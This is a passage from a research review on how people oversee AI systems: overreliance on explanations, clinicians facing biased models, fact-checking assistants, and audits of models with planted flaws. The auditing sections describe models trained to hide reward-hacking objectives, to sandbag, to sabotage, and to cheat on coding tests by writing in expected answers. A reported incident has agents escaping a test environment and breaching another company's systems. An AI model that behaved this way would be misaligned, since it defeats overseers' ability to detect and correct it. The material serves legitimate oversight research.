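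However, the ideal decision-maker is a demanding benchmark because, in the main calculation, it effectively knows which of the two answers is right. No display could give a real person that knowledge, so some of the discrimination loss reflects how hard LSAT questions are. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a less demanding benchmark.

### Routes through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. They chose mazes so that they could vary the two kinds of work separately. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The grids measured 10 by 10 (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

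The "AI" was a simulation that the researchers set to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a correct path to the exit when it was right and a path that went through a wall when it was wrong. Participants first practised with feedback, then worked without it. The researchers counted every accepted wrong answer as overreliance.

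Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's chosen exit, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. In easy mazes, the path made no difference. In medium mazes, people who saw the path seemed to accept fewer wrong answers, but the result was inconclusive. In hard mazes, they clearly accepted fewer. The published estimate of 1.74 appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the path. An exploratory analysis found that the path also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes.

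Study 2 tested the same information in a less convenient form. Another 170 people saw the path as a list of words beside the maze ("left, left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong answers in both medium and hard mazes than the people who had seen the path highlighted. They did about as badly as people with no explanation, although the list contained every step of the route.

Study 3 was a small exploratory test of whether overreliance could fall to zero. Sixteen people saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall, and fifteen others saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong answer, but with only fifteen people, that is still compatible with up to about 18% of people accepting at least one. The researchers also compared these new recruits with groups from the earlier studies, so not everyone in that comparison was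 randomly assigned.

In Study 4, each of 114 people did some hard mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, and the highlighted path again helped.

In study 5, 76 people chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The offer moved up or down after each choice, towards the point where the person valued both options equally. People valued explanations most when the explanations saved them the most work. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

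### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a choice between costs and benefits, which people may make without being aware of it. They describe the idea in words. In its simplest form, a person checks the AI's answer when

c < p × L

where c is the effort of checking, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, as the person sees it, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer.

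Suppose a person loses 50 cents for each wrong maze answer and thinks the AI errs one time in five. Accepting an answer unchecked then loses 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. If checking a hard maze without help feels like 15 cents' worth of work, the person accepts the AI's answer. A highlighted path that cuts the work to 4 cents makes checking worthwhile. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 cent instead, the expected loss is 0.2 cents, and checking isn't worth the work with or without the path.

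An explanation can also change p. If a convincing display persuades the same person that the AI errs only one time in twenty, the expected loss falls to 2.5 cents. The 4-cent check then no longer seems worthwhile, so the person is less likely to check even though the explanation made checking cheaper.

This second effect is needed to explain what Bansal and colleagues found. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to save any work, and that the reasons given for LSAT answers were too hard to check. That would explain why explanations did not help, but not why people accepted more wrong answers with them than without. The maze studies could hardly have detected this effect, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave no accuracy figure and withheld feedback in the main phase.

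The simple rule also assumes that a check always reveals a mistake. If it reveals only a share q of mistakes, the person should check when c < q × p × L. Highlighted words are easy to read but seldom reveal whether the answer is right. For the person in the example, reading a few of them might feel like 1 cent's worth of work, but if it exposes one mistake in twenty, it is worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 cents.

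### Readable models and long conversations

Two workshop papers on simple models suggest that explanations should not always be as easy to follow as possible, though the maze studies might imply that they should. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared the decisions people made with a black-box model to those they made with an interpretable one, accounting for what people already believed and how much a rational person would have relied on the model. Interpretable models could lead to overreliance, and the amount differed between models that most researchers would consider equally interpretable.

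In a companion experiment from *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model in two logically equivalent forms. Some people saw a set of if-then rules, and others a score that adds up points. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole numbers with decimals, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

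A path that is easy to follow helps a person check whether it leads to the exit, while a score that is easy to add up helps them reproduce the model's answer. Reproducing the answer doesn't help them catch a mistake if the score itself is wrong. People in the apartment experiments may have had the same problem when they saw a simple price per bathroom.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) offered people a much larger choice of explanations. Their 306 participants each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the most influential features and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same material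 through a scripted chat, and one version of the chat kept returning to the person's own reasons. The last group could put questions in their own words to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

| Interface | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
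| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

Every group with explanations gave up right answers far more often than the control group did. They also tended to accept more good advice, so accuracy did not differ reliably (p = .059). A general readiness to accept advice explains part of this pattern. But people who talked to the GPT-4 assistant dropped their right answers for wrong advice 89% of the time and accepted right advice only 48% of the time, which suggests that they also became worse at telling right advice from wrong. These scores are rough, because each person saw only three wrong predictions and the measure counts only those where the person's first answer was right. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after preregistering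 the study.

The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as the control group and resisted wrong advice least, which makes it hard to believe that people accept wrong answers merely to save effort. Some of the extra time was spent opening the two explanations that participants were required to view, and some was probably spent waiting for replies. Still, the group read a good deal, and nothing they read could establish whether an applicant would repay the loan. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. The GPT-4 group was indeed worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the model.

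Committing to an answer first did not protect these participants, though it may have protected the people who priced every apartment before seeing the model. These participants received advice after each first answer, as an overseer would in daily work.

### Tasks without a wall

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the review experiments, consider the maze unusual because finding a way through takes a long search, while checking a proposed path only requires following it. Many puzzles share this property, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Judging whether a defendant will reoffend is different, because a list of influential features describes how the model reached its prediction but doesn't show whether the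 prediction will come true.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had been enough without an explanation. This division is suspiciously clean, given that Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published. They also count a quiz-game experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as one where people and AI did better together, although Bansal and colleagues had listed it among those in which the AI would have done better alone.

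The maze studies refute the idea that people inevitably overrely on AI when they see an explanation. They support a narrower claim about tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. Even for those tasks, a bad explanation always meant a wrong answer in these studies, because every wrong answer came with a path through a wall and every right answer came with a correct path. Real systems can give a right answer for bad reasons, or a wrong one for reasons that look sound. A computer can also instantly test whether a path crosses a wall. Software that could detect where to turn the path blue could also detect that its answer was unsupported and search again without involving a person.

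Some ordinary tasks resemble the maze task. Fok and Weld give the example of a factual question answered with a passage from a trusted source, which a reader can check against the answer. Readers can also spot mistakes in some written explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with an explanation that contradicted itself. A reader can see a contradiction without knowing the answer, much as they can see a path crossing a wall in the maze. But a language model can also write a wrong explanation that contains no contradiction.

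## Clinicians, data scientists and auditors given explanations or model internals

Most people in the apartment, review and maze experiments had no special knowledge of the task. A doctor can compare an AI's diagnosis with a patient's history and blood tests, and an engineer who has trained models knows common ways they fail. But experiments with clinicians give little evidence that such knowledge helps people catch more mistakes or get more from an explanation. People who spend their time searching a model for flaws have sometimes done much better, but it is less clear how much seeing inside the model helped them.

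### Hospital clinicians and a model biased by age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour and colleagues, was published in JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states took part online. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

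The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI help, to establish a baseline. They saw an AI model's ratings for the three diseases with the next six patients, and advice from an imaginary colleague with the last. Along with the AI's ratings, 226 of the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on.

Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The researchers considered these heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

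| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, which was not a statistically significant difference. They added nearly as much, 1.5 points, with the sound model. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased models than with the sound one. Unlike the weights in the apartment experiments, the heatmaps did no visible harm.

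Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinician correctly judges not to have it. Clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, and The Hospitalist reports that heatmaps did little to correct this.

To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that the model is therefore not responding to disease in the lungs, and discount the model's rating. The patient might still have pneumonia, since many people over 80 do. A maze answer is certainly wrong if its path crosses a wall, but a heatmap over bone shows only that the model's rating had a poor basis, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

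The study was a web survey of clinicians who treat patients, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better. But neurosurgeons also gained little from heatmaps in an experiment described in the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. The review also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated a similar kind of heatmap highly for trust and ease of understanding.

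### A danger the model did not consider

A list of the features a model used cannot show a clinician what the model left out. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, built two test cases around such an omission. They asked 23 health professionals whether to hospitalize each of ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET recommended an action based on the likely severity of the COVID-19, but it does not account for emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment.

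One patient, Daniel, had kidney trouble caused by chemotherapy he had received three days earlier. The 23 professionals saw only the CORONET tool's score and its recommendation to send him home, and 15 agreed. Christine's recent chemotherapy also made discharge unsafe. For her, the professionals also saw a chart of the features behind the recommendation, and 11 sent her home.

The share of participants accepting the error fell from 65% to 48%, a difference of four people out of 23. The change in display may not have caused the drop, because each patient appeared with only one display and everyone saw the patients in the same order. Christine's danger may have been easier to spot, or participants may have learned to be more careful by the time they saw her case.

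Wysocki and colleagues also timed the decisions. When people agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds with the chart and 48 seconds without it. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with the chart and 61 without, though that difference was not significant. The researchers see a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency of people to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who agrees with a recommendation may glance at the chart, find a familiar reason and move on. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, because the charts always came in the second half.

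### Biased advice as an instruction or a flag

In an experiment on mental health emergencies, the wording of the AI's advice mattered more than the reader's expertise. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man in distress, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

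The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from one of two language models, one trained to treat all the men alike and the other to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag appeared exactly when the model would have recommended calling the police.

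The table shows how the biased model affected decisions, measured as odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds of calling the police for an African-American man divided by the odds for a white man, or the odds for a Muslim man divided by the odds for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

| | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Others, African-American | Others, Muslim |
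|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for instructions are reliably above 1, and none of the others differs reliably from 1. Clinical training did not protect people from the biased instructions.

The flags seem to have worked mainly by influencing people less than instructions did. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no reliable effect (odds ratio 0.87). People without clinical training also ignored flags from the unbiased model, so they avoided the bias partly by ignoring the AI altogether, which resembles a change in the criterion.

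Clinicians did follow flags from the unbiased model (1.57), which may mean they could tell good flags from bad ones. Adam and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the biased model suggested police more often overall and clinicians may have found this unreasonable. The difference is also of borderline statistical significance (about p = .05, by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals). By a similar calculation, flags produced reliably less religious bias than instructions did, but not reliably less racial bias.

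The experiment measured unequal treatment across many calls, so it gives no error detection rate for individual decisions. The researchers also mentioned race and religion explicitly in the text, which may have made participants more cautious. They note that a name or an accent might have revealed biases that the baseline did not.

### Random reasons for an insulin dose

Bad explanations can also accompany good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors behind each dose, such as recent blood sugar readings. Eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with somewhat more, chose doses for 40 cases. They did this first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose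 and its explanation, with the rounds at least a week apart.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the expert panel's dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanations brought doses slightly closer to the experts', but not significantly closer than the AI's dose alone did. Confidence rose clearly at each step. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the less experienced clinicians.

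For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations with faulty ones by randomly shuffling the factors and their supposed effects. Experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The researchers did not warn the clinicians. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the less experienced group.

The evidence here for this common worry about explanations is thin. He, Ying and colleagues report the result only as a benefit score that combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who noticed that the explanation was nonsense and became less confident would lower the score even if the dose remained correct. The researchers also left the AI's recommended doses unchanged, so the test shows how people respond to bad reasons for ordinary advice, not whether they catch wrong doses.

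### Feature attributions that did not expose defective models

While clinicians mostly judge one patient at a time, data scientists and engineers have to decide whether a model is fit for use. Many have used feature attributions for this, which score each part of an input for its effect on the output. The heatmaps in the hospital study are one example. A well-known 2016 demonstration used attributions to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

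In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, while others had been trained on wrongly labelled pictures, had lost part of their training, or relied on the background instead of the animal.

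People firmly rejected the models that had learned from wrong labels or lost part of their training, but they did so because they could see that the breed names were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three types of attribution map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. The maps exposed the flaw, and most testers noticed that they did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

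In the 2020 experiment, people could check the labels by looking at the dogs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people do not know what kind of flaw to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and told only some of them which misleading signals a model might have learned. The explanations were pixel heatmaps, scores for how much named concepts affected the output, or the training images that most influenced it. The table gives the median rating on the same scale from 1 to 5.

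| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, defective model | Told, sound model | Told, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pixel heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who did not know what to look for, and that only named concepts worked for those who did. Their median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. With heatmaps or named concepts, uninformed participants rated the defective model one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated them the same. But the lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, which is not a rejection. Training images made people more doubtful of both sound and defective models.

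The researchers also compared the explanations directly, without participants. In one test, they pasted a hospital's tag onto X-rays of young children's hands so that a model learned to estimate age from the tag. Heatmaps highlighted the tag on images that contained it, but gave no clear sign of the defect on ordinary X-rays. An engineer who does not suspect tags has little reason to pick the images that would reveal the problem. Heatmaps also often highlighted tags for sound models that did not rely on them, so an engineer who did suspect tags could easily conclude that a good model was defective.

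These studies tested image classifiers with the tools available at the time. Researchers have since built many tools for reading the internal activity of language models, including some that describe it in plain English. Investigators in the newer studies can usually question the model as well, which the testers in the earlier experiments could not do.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known evidence for giving people access to a model's internals comes from an auditing game, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask teams who do not know what it is to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in how its training rewarded it, and to hide that objective. Three of the four teams discovered it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Goyal, Cen and Ho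 (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send messages to the model and read its replies.

This shows that people can uncover a concealed flaw when they have enough access, but not that access made the difference. If access were irrelevant and exactly one of four equally skilled teams failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access. Researchers usually want the chance of such a coincidence to be at most one in twenty. Even if every team with access succeeded and every team without it failed, they would need three teams of each kind, because there are 20 ways to pick three teams out of six.

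To find out which kind of access helped, researchers would need new teams, some with only the weights and others with only the training data. Adding more teams that had both would not separate the two effects, and the original teams already know the answer. The data could easily have mattered more. *AuditBench* used training documents that described the planted behaviour, an approach that Sheshadri and colleagues say Marks's work inspired. An auditor with documents like that can search them for suspicious passages without looking at the weights.

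*AuditBench* also mentions a later game in which access to inputs and outputs alone was again not enough for people to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But auditors can do well when a model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and wrongly accused neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and five models are too few to estimate the rates of detection or false accusation well.

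### AI investigators distracted by their tools

To run auditing games repeatedly, researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each game without memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Games played by agents don't provide direct evidence about people, but they allow a much better comparison of tools than four human teams can.

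Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time.

| Added tool | Success rate |
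|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that writes many prompts to make the model produce a user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

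The three best tools produced many varied examples of the model's behaviour without using its internals. Five tools that did use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on those most effectively trained not to confess.

Additional information sometimes led agents away from flaws they would have found without it. Agents with the summaries of earlier conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Agents with summaries found a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong more often, in 41 of 64 games compared with 17. But they found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 games, compared with 60 for agents that could only chat. The honesty adjustment made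 models report faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

A useful clue from the internals did not always lead to the right conclusion either. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A tool correctly pointed to programming problems and their required formats, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. On another model, the same tool suggested a topic to ask about, which helped the agents find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 games, up from 1. With two of the tools that generated examples, they found it in 15.

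Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help with their tools. Software can also use internals without becoming distracted. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to do three kinds of audit and varied how much of a model's internal activity each could read. Detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one depended on access. More queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access for measuring a gap in how a model treated two groups. Some access to internals helped a great deal in spotting lies, but further access did not always help with types of lie missing from the training examples.

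### Judging one output and searching for a flaw

A clinician at a bedside must decide about one patient, usually within minutes, and has no particular reason to suspect the model. An auditor in a game knows that the model may have a flaw, can choose its inputs, and needs to find the flaw only once.

An auditor could test the model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80 by running it on 100 X-rays of people without pneumonia, half of them over 80. If it reported pneumonia in 45 of the older patients and 5 of the younger ones, the auditor could see the bias from those two numbers without a heatmap. A clinician who sees one 84-year-old with a high pneumonia rating cannot tell whether age or disease caused it.

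Signal detection theory can express this advantage. If an investigator forms an independent impression of each of n outputs and averages them, the random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of n. Sensitivity for telling a flawed model from a sound one therefore grows:

d′ for n outputs = √n × d′ for one output

Assume that d′ for one output is 0.5 and that the investigator's threshold is midway between the two curves. After seeing one output, the investigator would flag 60% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones, which is barely better than guessing. After 16 outputs, d′ is 2, and the investigator would flag 84% of flawed models and 16% of sound ones. This calculation treats the investigator's impressions as independent, which they seldom are in practice, and a rare flaw may not appear in any of the 16 outputs. The calculation also applies to the model as a whole, so an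 investigator could know that a model is biased without knowing whether its rating for the next patient is wrong.

The difference between the two jobs explains a good deal, but neither spending longer on a case nor looking for flaws is enough. The people who discussed loan applicants with a GPT-4 assistant took about an hour and still gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. The testers in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues had to judge entire models, and many remained unsure about the defective ones. They could only look at the pictures they were given, so they had no way to test their suspicions. For example, they could not check whether a model relied on backgrounds by pasting the same dog onto grass and snow and seeing whether the label changed.

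The *AuditBench* results also suggest that testing the model helps overseers. The agents gained most from tools that produced more examples of the model's behaviour, and internals helped when the agents used them to choose a question to put to the model. The researchers who ran the apartment experiments used their model's weights similarly, to work out which apartment would expose its flaw. A clinician with a heatmap has a similar clue but cannot follow it up by running the model on other patients.

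This explanation rests on comparing very different studies, none of which gave the same people the same information for both jobs. Researchers could test it directly by giving doctors the age-biased model and its heatmaps, letting half of them run it on X-rays of their choice for an afternoon, and then having everyone diagnose new patients with its help. If the freedom to test the model makes the difference, the doctors who had it should catch more of the model's errors. If they do not, the auditors probably succeeded more because of their training or the kinds of flaw that researchers choose to plant.

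Investigators of real incidents cannot always choose their questions or query the model. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. This was the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

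## A fact-checking assistant with its parts switched on and off

An overseer who cannot test a model may still check its output against outside sources. Jain and colleagues built their fact-checking assistant for this purpose and hid different parts of its output from different groups. People judged sentences more accurately when they saw the web pages it had found and the passages it had quoted. Those who also saw its rationale and verdict repeated many of its mistakes.

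### From a sentence to a verdict

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as the truth.

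The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most useful quotations as evidence.
4. It writes a rationale for each claim, citing the evidence.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

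For example, for a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it might quote one page on how much of the vitamin they contain and another on how much an adult needs. Software checks that every quotation appears word for word in the search results, which catches invented quotations but not misleading ones.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and kept the runs with a valid format, about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the final one, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the final verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence. The scores matched the assistant's accuracy fairly well.

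The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and an average person working without it was right on 75.1%. Having people redo all of its work would therefore have added more mistakes than it removed. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3%. Jain and colleagues let the assistant decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. They then asked whether the assistant could still help people with these hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were.

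### Nine displays and a control group

The researchers recruited ten separate groups through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without the assistant. The other nine saw different parts of its output, along with warnings that it could be wrong. Everyone could search the web.

| Display | Overall accuracy | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
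|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and rationale, with or without confidence | No reliable difference | Better | No reliable difference |
| Verdict alone | No reliable difference | Better | No reliable difference |
| Verdict and confidence | No reliable difference | Better | Worse (p = .042) |
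| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Worse (p < .001) |
| The same with confidence | No reliable difference | 84% | Worse (p < .001) |
| Two opposing outputs ("debate") | 64.9% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The paper gives two figures for accuracy without the assistant, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the appendices. Only the lower figure matches the split into right and wrong verdicts (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4), so the gain from evidence was about six points rather than four.

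Search results with evidence were the only display that reliably improved people's overall accuracy (p = .023). They mostly helped when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

People who saw the evidence, rationale and verdict did even better when the assistant was right. But their overall average implies that they overrelied on it when it was wrong, judging only about 45% of sentences correctly, compared with 61.5% for people without it.

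Adding a confidence score did not prevent this, even though the score was never above 62% on these sentences. The scores were all low, unlike those in the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, so people could not use them to tell good verdicts from bad ones. The scores could only have made people more sceptical in general, and apparently they did not make them sceptical enough.

The debate display showed two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. People did not overrely on either, but they gained nothing from the correct one. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored it. They had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate, which has had mixed results in other studies.

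These results do not include an error detection rate for Gemini's sentences. Jain and colleagues split the data by whether the assistant's verdict was right, not by whether the sentence was true. An overseer who follows a wrong verdict may be accepting a false sentence or rejecting a true one, and the published averages combine both cases.

### How people and the assistant reached 91.3%

To combine human judgements with the assistant's, the researchers needed several people's opinions on each sentence. They reran the evidence display with 264 people and took the majority vote.

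| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | Right among those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | About 169 | 87.7% |
| People without the assistant, by majority | About 200 | 89.3% |
| People with search results and evidence, by majority | About 237 | 91.3% |

The assistant decided the other 1,638 sentences in every row, so the whole improvement comes from the 280. The difference between 89.3% and 91.3% is reliable (p = .001), but evidence may not have caused all of it. The people without the assistant took part in the first round of the study. The evidence group came later and was open to all earlier participants, so many of its members had practised. In the final round, when both groups had practice, combining the assistant with unassisted people gave 90.3% accuracy and combining it with people who saw evidence gave 90.5%.

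The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences. They acknowledge it might work less well on new ones.

The combined system still made about 167 mistakes. By the published figures, roughly 125 of them were mistakes the assistant made with confidence. These never reached an overseer, so better displays could not have helped anyone catch them.

### Practice removed the benefit

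For the final round, Jain and colleagues recruited an average of 471 people per group from the same pool, many of whom had done similar work before. Individuals working without the assistant were now right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing people evidence no longer made a reliable difference to their accuracy. People who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, reliably less often than people with no assistant (p = .004).

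One possible reason is that practised people had learned to find good evidence themselves but apparently not to discount the assistant's verdicts. People who saw the evidence, rationale and verdict in the earlier round had scored 69.8%, so accuracy with the fuller displays stayed at about 70% while unassisted people improved.

In a separate test, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgements were correct, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Even with the bonus, people who saw the rationale and verdict did worse than unassisted people when the assistant was wrong. People who saw evidence were 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.9% for those without the assistant, but the difference was not reliable (p = .35). In the maze experiments, by contrast, people accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake.

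The study's support for showing evidence therefore comes mainly from one comparison among people who had not practised. The researchers compared nine displays with the control group, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about .006. The harm from showing the rationale and verdict together is better established, because it appeared with and without the confidence score, and again when people could earn a bonus.

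### Retrieved passages and clickable sources

Two other experiments support showing people evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. Others saw a verdict and rationale that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

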